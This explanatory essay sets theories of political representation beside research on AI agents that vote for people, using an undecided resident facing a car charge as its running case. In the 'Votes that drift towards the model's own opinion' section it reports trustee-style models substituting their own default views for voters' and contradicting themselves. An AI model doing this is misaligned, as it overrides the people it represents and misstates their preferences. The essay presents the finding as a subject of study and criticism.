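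Burke defended the debtors' bill in roughly the way Pitkin requires. He told an audience of merchants that lenders already allow for the risk of default, by refusing credit or raising the price, and so gain little from jailing debtors. This argument appealed to the merchants' own interest, and they could dispute it. His remarks about ordinary people needing guidance fit Pitkin's account much less well.

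Pitkin's condition constrains a representative less when people have no wishes. A councillor cannot be at odds with a preference that doesn't exist, so any vote meets this part of the test. The only remaining requirement is to act in the resident's interest, and a resident with no view of her own is poorly placed to notice if the councillor misjudges that interest.

Pitkin's account has a partial remedy. She required representatives to be always ready to respond, so that people can act when they do have something to say, but not to be responding all the time, since people are often indifferent. On this reading, the undecided resident is owed a real opportunity to object later, even though she has no objection now. That opportunity will help her only if the council can still change its decision.

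### How the next election encourages persuasion

In *Rethinking Representation*, Mansbridge (2003) describes four ways elected politicians relate to voters. In the traditional one, promissory representation, a candidate makes promises during a campaign, and voters later judge whether she kept them. Both of Bristol's members fit this description, since one promised obedience and the other promised judgement.

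In gyroscopic representation, a politician acts on her own convictions. Voters choose her because they like those convictions, and they don't expect to influence her after the election. In surrogate representation, a politician speaks for people outside her constituency, who cannot vote in her elections, as when a gay legislator takes up the concerns of gay people across the country.

Anticipatory representation, in which a politician tries to please voters as they will be at the next election, is the form most relevant to unformed preferences. She may depart from what voters wanted when they elected her, and from what they want today, if she expects them to approve by the time they vote again. When she makes the decision, she can only guess what they will think by then.

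Suppose a ward has 1,000 voters, all of whom will judge their councillor on the car charge alone. 300 firmly support it, 350 firmly oppose it, and 350 have no view. If she expects the undecided voters to split evenly, she forecasts 475 for the charge and 525 against, so the safe course is to vote against it. But if she could win over 60% of them by campaigning for the charge, it would gain 210 supporters and 140 opponents, for a total of 510 to 490. The safe course would then be to vote for the charge and start campaigning.

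In both cases she does what most of her voters will want at the next election, and a researcher who compared her vote with a poll taken then would find her responsive. The cases differ only in how confident she is that she can persuade voters. Because she can affect the opinion by which they will judge her, she has a motive to change it, and people who don't yet have a view are usually the easiest to persuade.

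That may be good for the undecided, because a politician who wants their approval has reason to explain the policy, answer questions and find out what would worry them. But she needs only 26 more supporters than an even split would give her, and it doesn't matter to her seat whether accurate or invented figures on air quality convinced them. She also has little reason to spend time on a resident who never votes.

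Voters can check a promise against what the politician did, but they can't check anticipatory representation this way, because she never promised to follow an opinion that didn't yet exist. Mansbridge argues that her three newer forms of representation fail the standards of accountability that suit promises, and need deliberative standards that apply to the whole system. For anticipatory representation, that means examining whether communication with politicians between elections leaves voters better informed or misled. The councillor's conduct matters, but so do local newspapers and opposition parties that could expose invented figures.

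Mansbridge's later work, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two ways voters can get a representative to do what they want. They can monitor her and punish her for bad behaviour, or they can select someone who already has her own reasons to do it. Selection makes punishment less central, but she still has a duty to explain herself. Sometimes she only states her reasons, as a court does when it publishes an opinion. In what Mansbridge calls deliberative accountability, she and her voters question each other and find out whether they still agree and why. This suits undecided voters better, because people without a view may be unable to judge an explanation until they have asked about it.

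### Rehfeld's three questions

Burke and the ward councillor both look to what voters will think later, but Burke was willing to lose his seat. Calling Burke a trustee and the councillor a delegate would not capture this difference, because the councillor isn't following anyone's instructions.

Andrew Rehfeld's *Representation Rethought* (2009) splits the old contrast into three questions. Does the representative aim at the good of everyone or of a part, such as her own constituents? Does she rely on her own judgement of what that good requires, or on somebody else's? And how much does the prospect of reward or punishment, such as losing an election, change what she does?

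Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which gives eight combinations. Burke's trustee aims at the good of the nation, relies on his own judgement and is hard to sway with threats. The delegate is his opposite on all three counts. But a councillor could pursue the good of her own ward, rely on her own judgement and still worry constantly about re-election. Another could aim at the good of the whole city while deferring to its transport engineers.

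Given this split, a councillor doesn't have to be a trustee just because a resident has no opinion. The resident's lack of opinion affects only whose judgement the councillor can rely on. The councillor can still aim at this resident's good rather than the city's, and the resident can still vote the councillor out, perhaps because she dislikes how the charge turned out. The councillor doesn't have to use her own judgement either. She could rely on a doctor, on neighbours in a similar position, or on someone the resident trusts.

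Rehfeld's scheme describes representatives without establishing which combination is best, but it can show where an argument for one of them is incomplete. Expertise on air pollution may justify a councillor in relying on her own judgement of what the charge would do, but it is not a reason to make her harder to remove.

### Disch's argument against responsiveness

Lisa Disch, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that what voters think, now or later, is a weaker check on their representative than the discussion so far implies.

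People usually judge a democracy by its responsiveness, meaning how closely representatives' actions match what citizens want. But if a representative created the preference she then acted on, the match is no evidence that she followed citizens.

This is a practical difficulty because research on public opinion shows that voters' answers are often unstable and depend on which considerations a question brings to mind. Politicians supply many of those considerations by deciding which issues to fight over and how to describe them. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) says that researchers who expect representatives to respond to citizens' preferences, and then find that those preferences are like this, face a "dilemma of democratic competence". They may conclude that citizens lack the competence democracy requires, but Disch thinks the fault lies with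 the researchers' expectation.

Responsiveness therefore can't be the whole test of good representation. Thomas Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* draws the same conclusion from her article, arguing that if politicians shape voters' preferences, those preferences cannot be an independent benchmark for judging what the politicians do.

The argument is convincing to the extent that politicians shape people's preferences, and this varies. Some voters hold the same view for decades whatever their representatives say. Many campaigns fail, which would be hard to explain if politicians could create preferences at will. People's own circumstances, such as an illness in the family or a long drive to work, evidently make some appeals succeed and others fail. Responsiveness therefore remains a fair test on questions where people have firm opinions, but becomes less informative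 as the share of undecided people grows.

In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, Disch describes what she calls the constituency paradox. Democratic representation has to start from groups of people with shared interests, but those groups and interests take shape only through representation. We want to control our representatives, but we also want them to bring about things we hadn't imagined. A good representative defers to her constituents' wishes while trying to transform them.

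Most of Disch's examples are of people who came to support something they had never requested. She says that Americans in the 1970s gave little thought to lead in petrol, but others thought about it for them and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded fuel. During the civil rights movement, an organisation of young activists proposed "freedom schools" for black Southerners. Sharecroppers had not necessarily asked for these schools, but they flocked to them once they opened.

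She calls this work mobilisation, and thinks democracy needs it because large numbers of people rarely organise themselves. Those who do are most often wealthy people who feel their property is under threat. If representatives waited for ready-made demands, they would hear mainly from those who already had the most influence. This is a serious objection to the delegate view when a resident is undecided. Shopkeepers who expect to lose customers will probably instruct the councillor without being asked, while a woman who works nights may never do so.

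Disch proposes reflexivity, rather than responsiveness, as the measure of legitimate representation. A system is reflexive to the extent that it brings out objections from the people it represents, including ones they have not yet put into words, and has to take those objections into account. This test doesn't require anyone's preferences to exist beforehand. It applies to the whole system, so one politician may argue for a single side as long as other politicians, journalists and campaigners can challenge her.

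### Can reflexivity rule out manipulation?

If representatives help form the preferences they act on, it is hard to say what would count as forming them badly. Manipulation is usually criticized for leading people away from what they really want or what is good for them. Someone who thinks representation entirely creates people's interests has no independent standard for either. New Books Network's summary of Disch's *Making Constituencies* (2021) lists manipulation among the worries that arise once we accept that politicians shape preferences.

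Disch replies that she is willing to tolerate more of what might look like manipulation than most people would, but that she still sets a limit. Her example of going past it is the Iraq war. She says the American and British governments had already agreed to invade when they staged a search for weapons of mass destruction, so that the public would think the decision depended on what the search found. In her view this was worse than an ordinary lie, because the governments pretended to conduct an inquiry when its findings could not change their decision.

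This is a good answer because it lets us condemn a sham inquiry without knowing what the public would have wanted otherwise, as long as we know that the governments hid what they were doing. A councillor who held a public consultation after promising her vote to a developer would be wrong for the same reason, even if no resident had an opinion beforehand.

The line still misses some cases. A councillor who sincerely believes in the charge could, without pretending to do anything, tell residents only about children's lungs and never mention the cost to night workers. Disch replies that people who hear many different messages think more deeply and reach better answers than people who hear one. James Druckman and Dennis Chong, whose experiments on wording Disch cites, found only partial support for this. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they reported that competition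 between rival presentations of an issue changes their influence on people's opinions but does not remove it.

By the standard of reflexivity, the missing message would count as a fault in the system, because nobody drew out the night workers' objection. But objections often come late, and undecided people are the least likely to raise one in time. Disch discusses Flint, Michigan, where residents, churches and citizen scientists forced the country to pay attention to contaminated drinking water. She admires the mobilisation but doubts that anyone in Flint would think it worth being poisoned for. She admits it is "kind of a stumper" when the interviewer asks how people can correct leaders who set out to make voting harder.

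Her examples suggest that a representative who moves ahead of people's preferences risks much less when those people can try something and give it up. Sharecroppers who disliked the freedom schools could stop going, so they could form a preference from experience and still act on it. A country can't easily withdraw from a war. When a decision is hard to reverse, objections have to surface before it is made, so a representative has more reason to look for them.

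### How the councillor should vote

Suppose the undecided resident's own councillor has to choose between the same three options on Monday. The councillor knows that the resident said "no" on Friday, and knows about her night shift and her son's asthma.

Once a careful delegate knew how little thought the resident had given her "no", she would ring her, explain the three options and follow her answer, rather than treat the "no" as an instruction. If the resident still had no view, the delegate would have no instruction from her to follow. The delegate could follow the residents who did have opinions, but that would give this resident's share of influence to her neighbours.

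Based on Burke's speech of 1774, she should listen to the resident, hear the debate and then vote for whatever is best for the city, including a charge on every car if the evidence favours it. Based on his speech of 1780, she could also ask herself before voting whether the resident would still think the vote was right in five years, after paying the charge and breathing the air.

On Pitkin's account, the councillor should start from what is good for the people she represents. A charge that exempts night workers looks best for this resident, because her son would breathe cleaner air and she wouldn't pay to drive to work. The councillor should be able to tell her so, and should take it seriously if the resident disagrees.

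How the councillor votes depends on which of Mansbridge's forms of representation she follows. If she campaigned on a promise to oppose any charge, promissory representation gives her a reason to keep her word, even to a resident who never noticed the promise. An anticipatory councillor would estimate what the resident will think by the next election and start trying to influence it. A gyroscopic councillor would vote on the convictions that got her elected. If the resident's own councillor votes against the charge, a councillor from another ward who campaigns on childhood asthma might act as the resident's surrogate.

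Rehfeld's questions would require her to say whether she was acting for this resident or the whole city, whose assessment of the charge she trusted, and whether the next election was affecting her answer. They would not determine how she should vote.

Disch's argument would put less weight on Monday. The councillor may campaign for the option she favours, as long as the resident can also hear from its opponents. She should seek out night workers, who are unlikely to come to a council meeting. And if the charge passes, she should press for a review after a year with the power to change or abolish it, because the resident may not discover that she objects until the first bill arrives.

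## Should a model repeat what people say or judge what serves them?

A councillor can decide vote by vote how closely to follow an undecided resident, but the developers of an AI agent settle much of this in advance, when they choose what it should predict. An agent built as a delegate predicts what the resident would say, while one built as a trustee estimates which outcome would serve her best. Researchers have tested both designs, though mostly on people who had already given an opinion or on invented people.

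### A good delegate doesn't have to be a copy

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), by Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that the obvious goal for a delegate, copying the person it represents, is both too strong and too weak a requirement. A delegate that met this requirement would, in any situation, say each thing with the same probability as the person would.

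Requiring each of an agent's messages to match what the person would have written is too strong a standard because much of what people say makes no difference to the decision. If a resident would write "I can't afford this" and her agent writes "the cost is too high for me", the agent has failed to copy her, but a council that reads for content would react the same way. The standard is also too weak because it checks one message at a time. A small error in the agent's first message can change the reply and lead to a conversation the resident would never have had, with errors building up from there.

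Jarrett and colleagues therefore judge a representative by where the decision ends up. In their model, each participant $i$ has a type $\theta_i$, which describes her preferences over the possible outcomes, and receives a payoff $g_i(\omega, \theta_i)$ from outcome $\omega$. A decision procedure turns what everyone says into an outcome. For one procedure and one payoff function, a representative is as good as the person if

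$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_i(\omega, \theta_i) \mid \text{person takes part}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[g_i(\omega, \theta_i) \mid \text{representative takes part}\right]$$

Equal expected payoffs don't guarantee equal outcomes. Suppose a neighbour who has made up his mind about the car charge gets a payoff of 10 from a charge with exemptions, 6 from no charge and 0 from a charge on every car. If he attends the meeting, the first two outcomes are equally likely, so his expected payoff is 8. A representative that secures the exemptions 80% of the time but gets a charge on every car the other 20% also gives him an expected payoff of 8. The full definition addresses this by using a family of procedures and payoff functions and scoring the representative on the largest gap across them. This representative fails if the family includes a payoff function that depends only on avoiding a charge on every car.

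It is hard to know in advance which features of a message are only style. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* reports nearly 6,000 simulated discussions in which language-model agents divided a budget on behalf of invented people. Agents whose principals told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative pulled the group's budget closer to what those principals wanted. A test based on outcomes can detect this. If the resident would have been brief and polite at the meeting, a long-winded and stubborn agent gives her more influence than she would have had in person, even if it represents her opinions exactly.

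### Replacing people who had already written an opinion

Jarrett and colleagues tested their definition on data from an earlier project, in which groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom discussed divisive questions such as a tax on large fortunes. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a statement the group might agree on. Each person then wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. Participants never saw one another's opinions or critiques. The data covers 2,290 people and 1,662 discussions.

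The researchers trained models to replace people only at the critique stage. Each model received the question, the draft, the opinion the person had just written, and that person's opinions and critiques on other questions. They trained a small model and one thirty times larger on about four-fifths of the discussions, and tested both on people and questions outside the training data.

To test whether the decision would be the same, the team reran the mediator with the models' critiques in place of the real ones. When the models lacked the extra training, the people they replaced were predicted to agree clearly less with the final statements. With the training, predicted agreement fell little or not at all, even when models replaced everyone in the group.

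Replacing the whole group is more informative than replacing one person, because the mediator tended to ignore a critique that was out of line with the others, so one bad replacement did little harm. Another language model compared the final statements with those based on the real critiques. The weakest model fell 13% short of the best possible score when it replaced one person and 30% short when it replaced everyone.

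Small models predicted a person's critique much better from her opinions and critiques on other subjects than from her demographic profile. This is encouraging for a personal agent, which could collect such material from its user over months.

In one printed example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad, and mentioned having said so earlier. The larger trained model wrote almost the same thing, while the smaller one only praised the draft. Because the participant had already made the point in the written opinion, the larger model only had to recognize that it still applied. The task would have been much harder with someone who had no opinion to repeat, but the experiment included nobody like that. Some participants may have written an opinion only because the form required one, but we can't tell which from the data.

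No participant read the statements that came out of the models' critiques, either. The agreement figures are another model's predictions of how much each person would agree. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the better test. They also present their representatives as a tool for simulating decisions, so that designers can improve a procedure before using it on real people, not as substitutes for people in actual decisions.

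### Where a change of mind fits in

This kind of delegate can change its position during a discussion because its next message depends on everything so far, including a draft statement that draws on other people's opinions. If people who oppose a tax often soften their position after reading a moderate draft, a model trained on their critiques can learn to do the same.

The payoff, however, depends on $\theta_i$, which stays the same throughout. Suppose a second neighbour initially values no charge at 6 and a charge with exemptions at 5. If she attended the discussion, she would come to value no charge at 3 and the charge with exemptions at 8. When she attends, the group chooses the charge with exemptions 60% of the time and no charge otherwise. When an agent that holds to her original view attends in her place, the group chooses the charge with exemptions only 30% of the time.

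Judged by her original values, the expected payoff is 5.4 if she attends and 5.7 if she sends the stubborn agent, so the agent does slightly better than she would. Judged by her later values, the expected payoff is 6.0 if she attends and 4.5 if she sends the agent, so the agent does much worse. A researcher who scores payoffs by the type she started with would miss this loss.

$\theta_i$ could instead stand for person $i$'s preferences after the discussion. Scoring the agent would then require knowing those preferences, which might depend on who else attended.

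The definition fits the undecided resident even less well, because she has no ranking for $\theta_i$ to describe. The closest substitute is to give her the same payoff from all three outcomes. Every representative would then pass the test, even one that spent the whole meeting demanding a charge on every car, because her expected payoff would be the same whatever it did. Pitkin's condition had a similar gap, but it still required the councillor to act in the resident's interest, which a payoff based only on preferences doesn't measure.

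### How well digital twins predict a person's choices

A personal agent also faces questions that its principal has never discussed with it. The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested a version of this problem with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro, the two main candidates. They made 8,719 choices involving 67 proposals. Language models trained on data from half of the volunteers then predicted the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation.

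The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 77% of choices correctly, and three others predicted about 70%. BERT, an older and simpler language model, got 51%, no better than chance. A more demanding baseline, which the thesis calls the bundle rule, assumes that left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models did better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's proposals over one from outside his programme, every model was right at least 80% of the time, against 71% for the rule. The models also correctly predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the bundle rule makes no prediction.

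The models had therefore learnt something beyond party loyalty, but they may simply have learnt which proposals were popular, because they were trained on other volunteers' choices among the same 67 proposals. Always guessing the more popular of the two might also have done well, but the results for individuals don't include that baseline. The experiment tested the models on new people but not on new proposals, so it shows that a model can make a reasonable guess about a stranger. A twin of the resident would instead have to infer her view on an eleventh issue from her views on ten others. The models are also old, since the chapter's results first appeared in 2024.

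Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the resident's case in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They built each twin by giving GPT-4.1, a language model, one American's answers to about 500 questions. They then ran 19 studies, many of them new, on both the people and their twins. To measure accuracy, they took the average gap between a person's answer and her twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale, and subtracted it from 1.

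The twins scored 0.748, while random answers would have scored 0.629. In earlier work with other tasks, people who answered the same questions twice scored 0.817 against their own first answers. On that rough comparison, the twins got a little over 60% of the way from random answers to a person's own consistency. But twins given only 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as those given all 500 answers, and the small difference could easily have been chance.

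The extra answers did help the twins reflect differences between people. Someone who gave a higher answer than most was more likely to have a twin that did too. But the average correlation between people and their twins was about 0.2, so differences among the twins account for roughly 4% of the variation among the people. The twins did worse on political questions than in other areas, and their answers varied less than people's did. A council that polled twins instead of residents would probably find fewer unusual opinions than residents actually hold.

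People may still be satisfied with an agent that speaks for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 746 Americans helped set budgets for AI safety. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they personally joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI system took their views and wrote the budget alone. The paper's headline figure is that agents recovered 68% of the difference in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation. That figure matches a separate questionnaire, while on the 10-point scale agents recovered only a little over half. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately.

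Yet when these people gave their preferred budgets again, their answers had shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent spoke for them and 15.4 points after they took part directly. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so much of this shift could be the ordinary instability that Converse found in voters. Whatever the cause, the agent had argued from an interview that no longer quite matched its principal's answers, and the principal was not in the discussion to update it.

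If many people have no view, even a perfect model of them will have mediocre accuracy. In the mostly undecided town, 20% of residents firmly prefer A and the other 80% answer at random. A model that correctly identified who was firm and who was guessing would predict all of the firm residents' answers and half of the rest, or 60% in total. A model that always predicted A would also get 60%. A developer who compared the two by accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that identified the undecided residents.

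### A trustee that looks thirty years ahead

*From Delegates to Trustees* compares how a delegate and a trustee vote on the same questions. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote biographies of 100 invented Americans with varied ages, incomes, religions and party loyalties. The researchers chose ten contested policies, such as a higher minimum wage and more immigration, and five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. They worded each policy in two opposite ways, so that a "yes" to one meant a "no" to the other.

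For the delegate votes, a language model read a person's biography and predicted how that person would vote. For the trustee votes, it estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well off the person would be if the policy passed and if it failed. The researchers also recorded each model's default, its answer when asked whether a policy would benefit society, with no voter specified.

They combined the trustee's estimates in two ways. One uses separate estimates for six consecutive five-year periods and discounts the later ones:

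$$U_{\text{yes}} = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t \, u_{\text{yes},t}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, all thirty years count equally. As $\alpha$ falls towards 0, the later years count for less, until only the first five matter. Suppose the agent estimates that the resident would get 55 in every period without the car charge, and 40, 45, 55, 65, 70 and 70 over the six periods with it, because her costs come first and her son's health improves later. The charge scores higher than no charge when $\alpha$ is 1 (345 to 330), but lower when $\alpha$ is 0.5 (about 91 to 108).

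The other method uses just one short-term and one long-term estimate:

$$U_{\text{yes}} = \alpha \, u_{\text{yes,short}} + (1 - \alpha) \, u_{\text{yes,long}}$$

Here $\alpha$ runs in the opposite direction, so a value of 1 counts only the short term. Maria, one of the invented voters, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. For universal healthcare, the model gave her scores of 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term if it passed, and 75 and 50 if it failed. The trustee votes yes for her if $\alpha$ is below 0.5 and no otherwise, including at exactly 0.5, where both options score 62.5.

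The paper averages the two methods along a single $\alpha$ scale and treats 1 as the long-term end, but does not say whether the researchers reversed the scale for the second method. If they did not, some of the votes reported as long-term reflect only the short term.

The time horizon often makes no difference to the trustee's vote. Margaret, another invented Republican, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. For a government pension for everyone over 65, the model gave her scores of 85 and 90 over the two time horizons if it passed, and 50 and 40 if it failed, so the trustee votes yes whatever the value of $\alpha$. The delegate voted no because it predicted that she would value self-reliance. The votes differ because the trustee scored only what the money would do for her, not her beliefs about who should provide it.

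### Votes that drift towards the model's own opinion

On the contested policies, the trustee voted with the model's default more often than the delegate did, for all four models and most groups of voters.

| Share of votes that match the model's default | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
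| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Income under \$50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over \$100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The defaults on these policies leaned liberal, so most of the change came from Republicans. The gap between Democrats and Republicans fell from 73 percentage points to 24. On some policies the disagreement disappeared. Support for universal healthcare among the invented voters rose from 65% with GPT-4o as delegate to 100% with GPT-4o as trustee.

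Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, averaged over the four models, and from 59% to 77% for Claude Sonnet alone. A bias toward answering yes could produce such a rise. But when the question was whether to reduce immigration, the share of voters opposed also rose, from about 70% to about 88%, averaging the paper's figures. A bias toward yes therefore does not fully explain the shift.

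On other policies the trustee did have that habit. GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food on behalf of every voter, but also voted to ban it on behalf of 97% of them. Claude Haiku voted for a universal pension on behalf of every voter, but for 72% of them it also voted for the view that pensions should be earned individually. These votes are not stable estimates of what would be good for each person. The paper suggests that GPT-4o mini is too weak to produce reliable estimates. GPT-4o contradicted itself much less, but it still voted to allow genetically modified food for all voters and to ban it for 37% of them.

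On topics with an expert consensus, the trustee's answers mostly moved closer to the experts' views. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Claude Sonnet agreed with the experts 17 percentage points more often as trustee than as delegate, and Claude Haiku 4 points more often, while GPT-4o mini agreed slightly less often. The paper concludes that a trustee may make better-informed decisions where experts agree but more biased ones where they don't.

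The experiment can't clearly show whether the trustees reasoned carefully from the evidence or just voted with the model's own opinion. Either would have moved them towards the experts, because the models' defaults on the consensus topics already matched the experts, except for Claude's on one wording about genetically modified food. Telling the two apart would require topics on which the model's default is wrong.

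Moving towards the default isn't proof of bias either. Several of the contested policies would give money or services to people on low incomes, and poorer voters changed more than richer ones. A fair estimate of Margaret's finances might well favour a pension. Personal benefit is a less convincing explanation for supporting eating less meat to protect the environment, but three of the four models voted for it on behalf of all 100 people, at least when the question used that wording.

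### What invented voters can't settle

The 100 voters are fictional, so there are no actual votes to check the delegate's predictions against. The trustee's estimates can't be checked either, because Margaret has no real health or savings to compare with what the model expected. The paper acknowledges this and suggests asking real people whether they would accept a trustee once they understood what it might do.

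It also matters that a language model wrote the biographies. A description like "staunch Republican" makes it easy to predict a vote from party alone, but real people's views fit their party less neatly. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) tested how well nine language models simulate people's opinions, using invented backstories, extra training and worked examples. No model passed all of the paper's quality checks with any of these methods.

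GPT-4o and the other models in the comparison are now several generations old. Newer models may estimate consequences better and give fewer contradictory answers. Their answers may also lean further toward the models' own views, since the two larger models in the study showed bigger differences between delegate and trustee than their smaller versions did. However, four models are too few to establish a trend.

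### When the person has no view

A delegate whose principal has no view will still produce a vote. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe how in a theoretical model. A person has a preference $\theta$, which they treat as a single number, and reveals some of it to her agent. The agent starts with a general idea $\mu$ of what people want. On average it expresses

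$$\mathbb{E}[\theta'] = \lambda \theta + (1 - \lambda)\mu$$

where $\lambda$ rises from 0 if she reveals nothing to 1 if she reveals everything. Suppose the agent starts from the idea that people support car charges at 80 on a scale of 100, and a resident's own support is 20. If she reveals enough to make $\lambda$ equal to 0.5, the agent speaks for a support of 50. If she tells it nothing, it speaks for 80.

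This is an assumption about how agents behave, and Chen and colleagues did not test it on people. It also requires her to have a preference she could reveal. The undecided resident has none, so the closest match is $\lambda = 0$, however willing she is to talk. The agent would then vote as it thinks people in general would, or as people of her age and income would if it knows those details. An agent that has heard her Friday "no" could do worse, by treating an answer she gave to get off the phone as a real $\theta$. Agents on platforms such as *Habermolt* could make the same mistake many times before anyone noticed.

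A trustee seems better suited to her because it doesn't require her opinion on the charge. But its decision does depend on how much her money matters to her compared with her son's breathing, and how much the next five years matter compared with the following twenty-five, and she hasn't worked out either. In the six-period example, the language model supplied the scores that combine her wages with her son's health, and whoever set $\alpha$ decided her vote, which was against the charge at 0.5 and for it at 1.

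When the resident is undecided, the delegate fills the gap with a guess about what similar people want, and the trustee fills it with the model's idea of what is good for her. The immigration votes suggest how much the two can differ. In that case, a researcher couldn't mark either vote as a mistake, because the resident has no answer of her own to compare it with.

None of these experiments let an agent report that its principal was undecided. The Brazilian models had to pick one of two proposals, and the delegates for the invented voters had to answer yes or no. The trustee's rule turned a tie into a "no", which favours the status quo on many policies. A developer could add an option to abstain and ask each question in both wordings to catch contradictions. This would expose an unreliable model but not show whether the resident has a view, since a reliable model can give the same firm answer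 twice on behalf of someone who has never thought about the question.

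## How do people's views change when they deliberate, and can a model predict the change?

An agent whose principal is undecided could try to predict the view she would reach after deliberating. The resident has no view of the car charge on Friday, but she would form one over a weekend of discussion, and the agent could use a good forecast of that view to decide how to vote on Monday. To make or check such a forecast, researchers need records of people's answers from before and after similar discussions.

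### A weekend of discussion with a survey at each end

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The organisers survey a random sample of the population before participants see any material. They prepare a briefing document with arguments for and against each proposal, and a committee of people with opposing views checks it for balance and accuracy.

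The participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, and the organisers assign them at random to small groups. A trained moderator takes each group through the competing arguments, and the group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Before going home, everyone fills in the original questionnaire again in private. Nobody has to vote in front of the others or reach a joint decision.

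Where they can, the organisers also give both surveys to a control group that doesn't attend. This matters because, as Converse found, many people change their answers between interviews even when nothing has happened.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the result describes a hypothetical public, better informed than the real one, and that participants still choose among options somebody else drew up. In the resident's city, the second survey could record her support for exemptions only if the organisers had listed them.

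### What 523 Americans changed their minds about

In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room, and all but three stayed to the end. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and rated each proposal from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions over roughly the same period.

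Some of the shifts were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Give every child a government-funded bond at birth | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
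| Raise the federal minimum wage to \$15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group's answers hardly changed. Democrats who turned against the spending proposals worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different economies.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of one party started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of the other party started at the opposite end, and most other members leaned towards their own party's end. The parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of the 26, and the narrowing was statistically significant relative to the control group on 20.

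Among people who had started at 0 or 10, the two sides moved closer on all 26. Someone at the end of a scale can only move inward, so some of this narrowing would appear in any repeat survey. But it was still significant on all 26 when compared with the control group. *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, the researchers' later account in Persuasion, applies the figure of 26 to participants in general, which overstates the published result.

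Democrats and Republicans sometimes moved closer together without both moving toward the middle. Democrats became more extreme on admitting fewer refugees, with opposition rising from 58% to 75%, but the gap narrowed because Republicans moved even more in the same direction.

### Ten months later

Most of the change in policy views faded. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024) surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020, and combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average had fallen from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it was back to 4.01. On the economy, they had moved right, from 4.26 to 4.79, and then returned to 4.34. Compared with the control group, almost no effect on policy views remained.

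In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 percentage points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute the difference to a "civic awakening" in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learnt more about politics, and became more confident that their opinions were worth hearing.

But part of the gap probably existed before the weekend. The participants started out better educated than the control group and about a third of a point more liberal on the policy score, and their balance of Democrats and Republicans was about 8 percentage points more Democratic. The researchers show that these differences stayed stable over time, so later dropouts don't explain the result, but the groups still differed from the start.

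Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading opinions are not a problem for a public consultation, because it is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. But an agent's prediction of the resident's view could be right on Sunday evening and wrong by next summer, so any test of the prediction has to specify a date.

### Do people come to rank the options along the same line?

Discussion can also change how people's rankings fit together. Suppose a third of the city ranks no charge first, a charge with exemptions second, and a charge on every car third. Another third ranks exemptions first, then every car, then no charge. The rest rank every car first, then no charge, then exemptions. Two-thirds of the city then prefer no charge to exemptions, two-thirds prefer exemptions to every car, and two-thirds prefer every car to no charge. Whichever option the council picks, two-thirds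 of the city would prefer a particular alternative.

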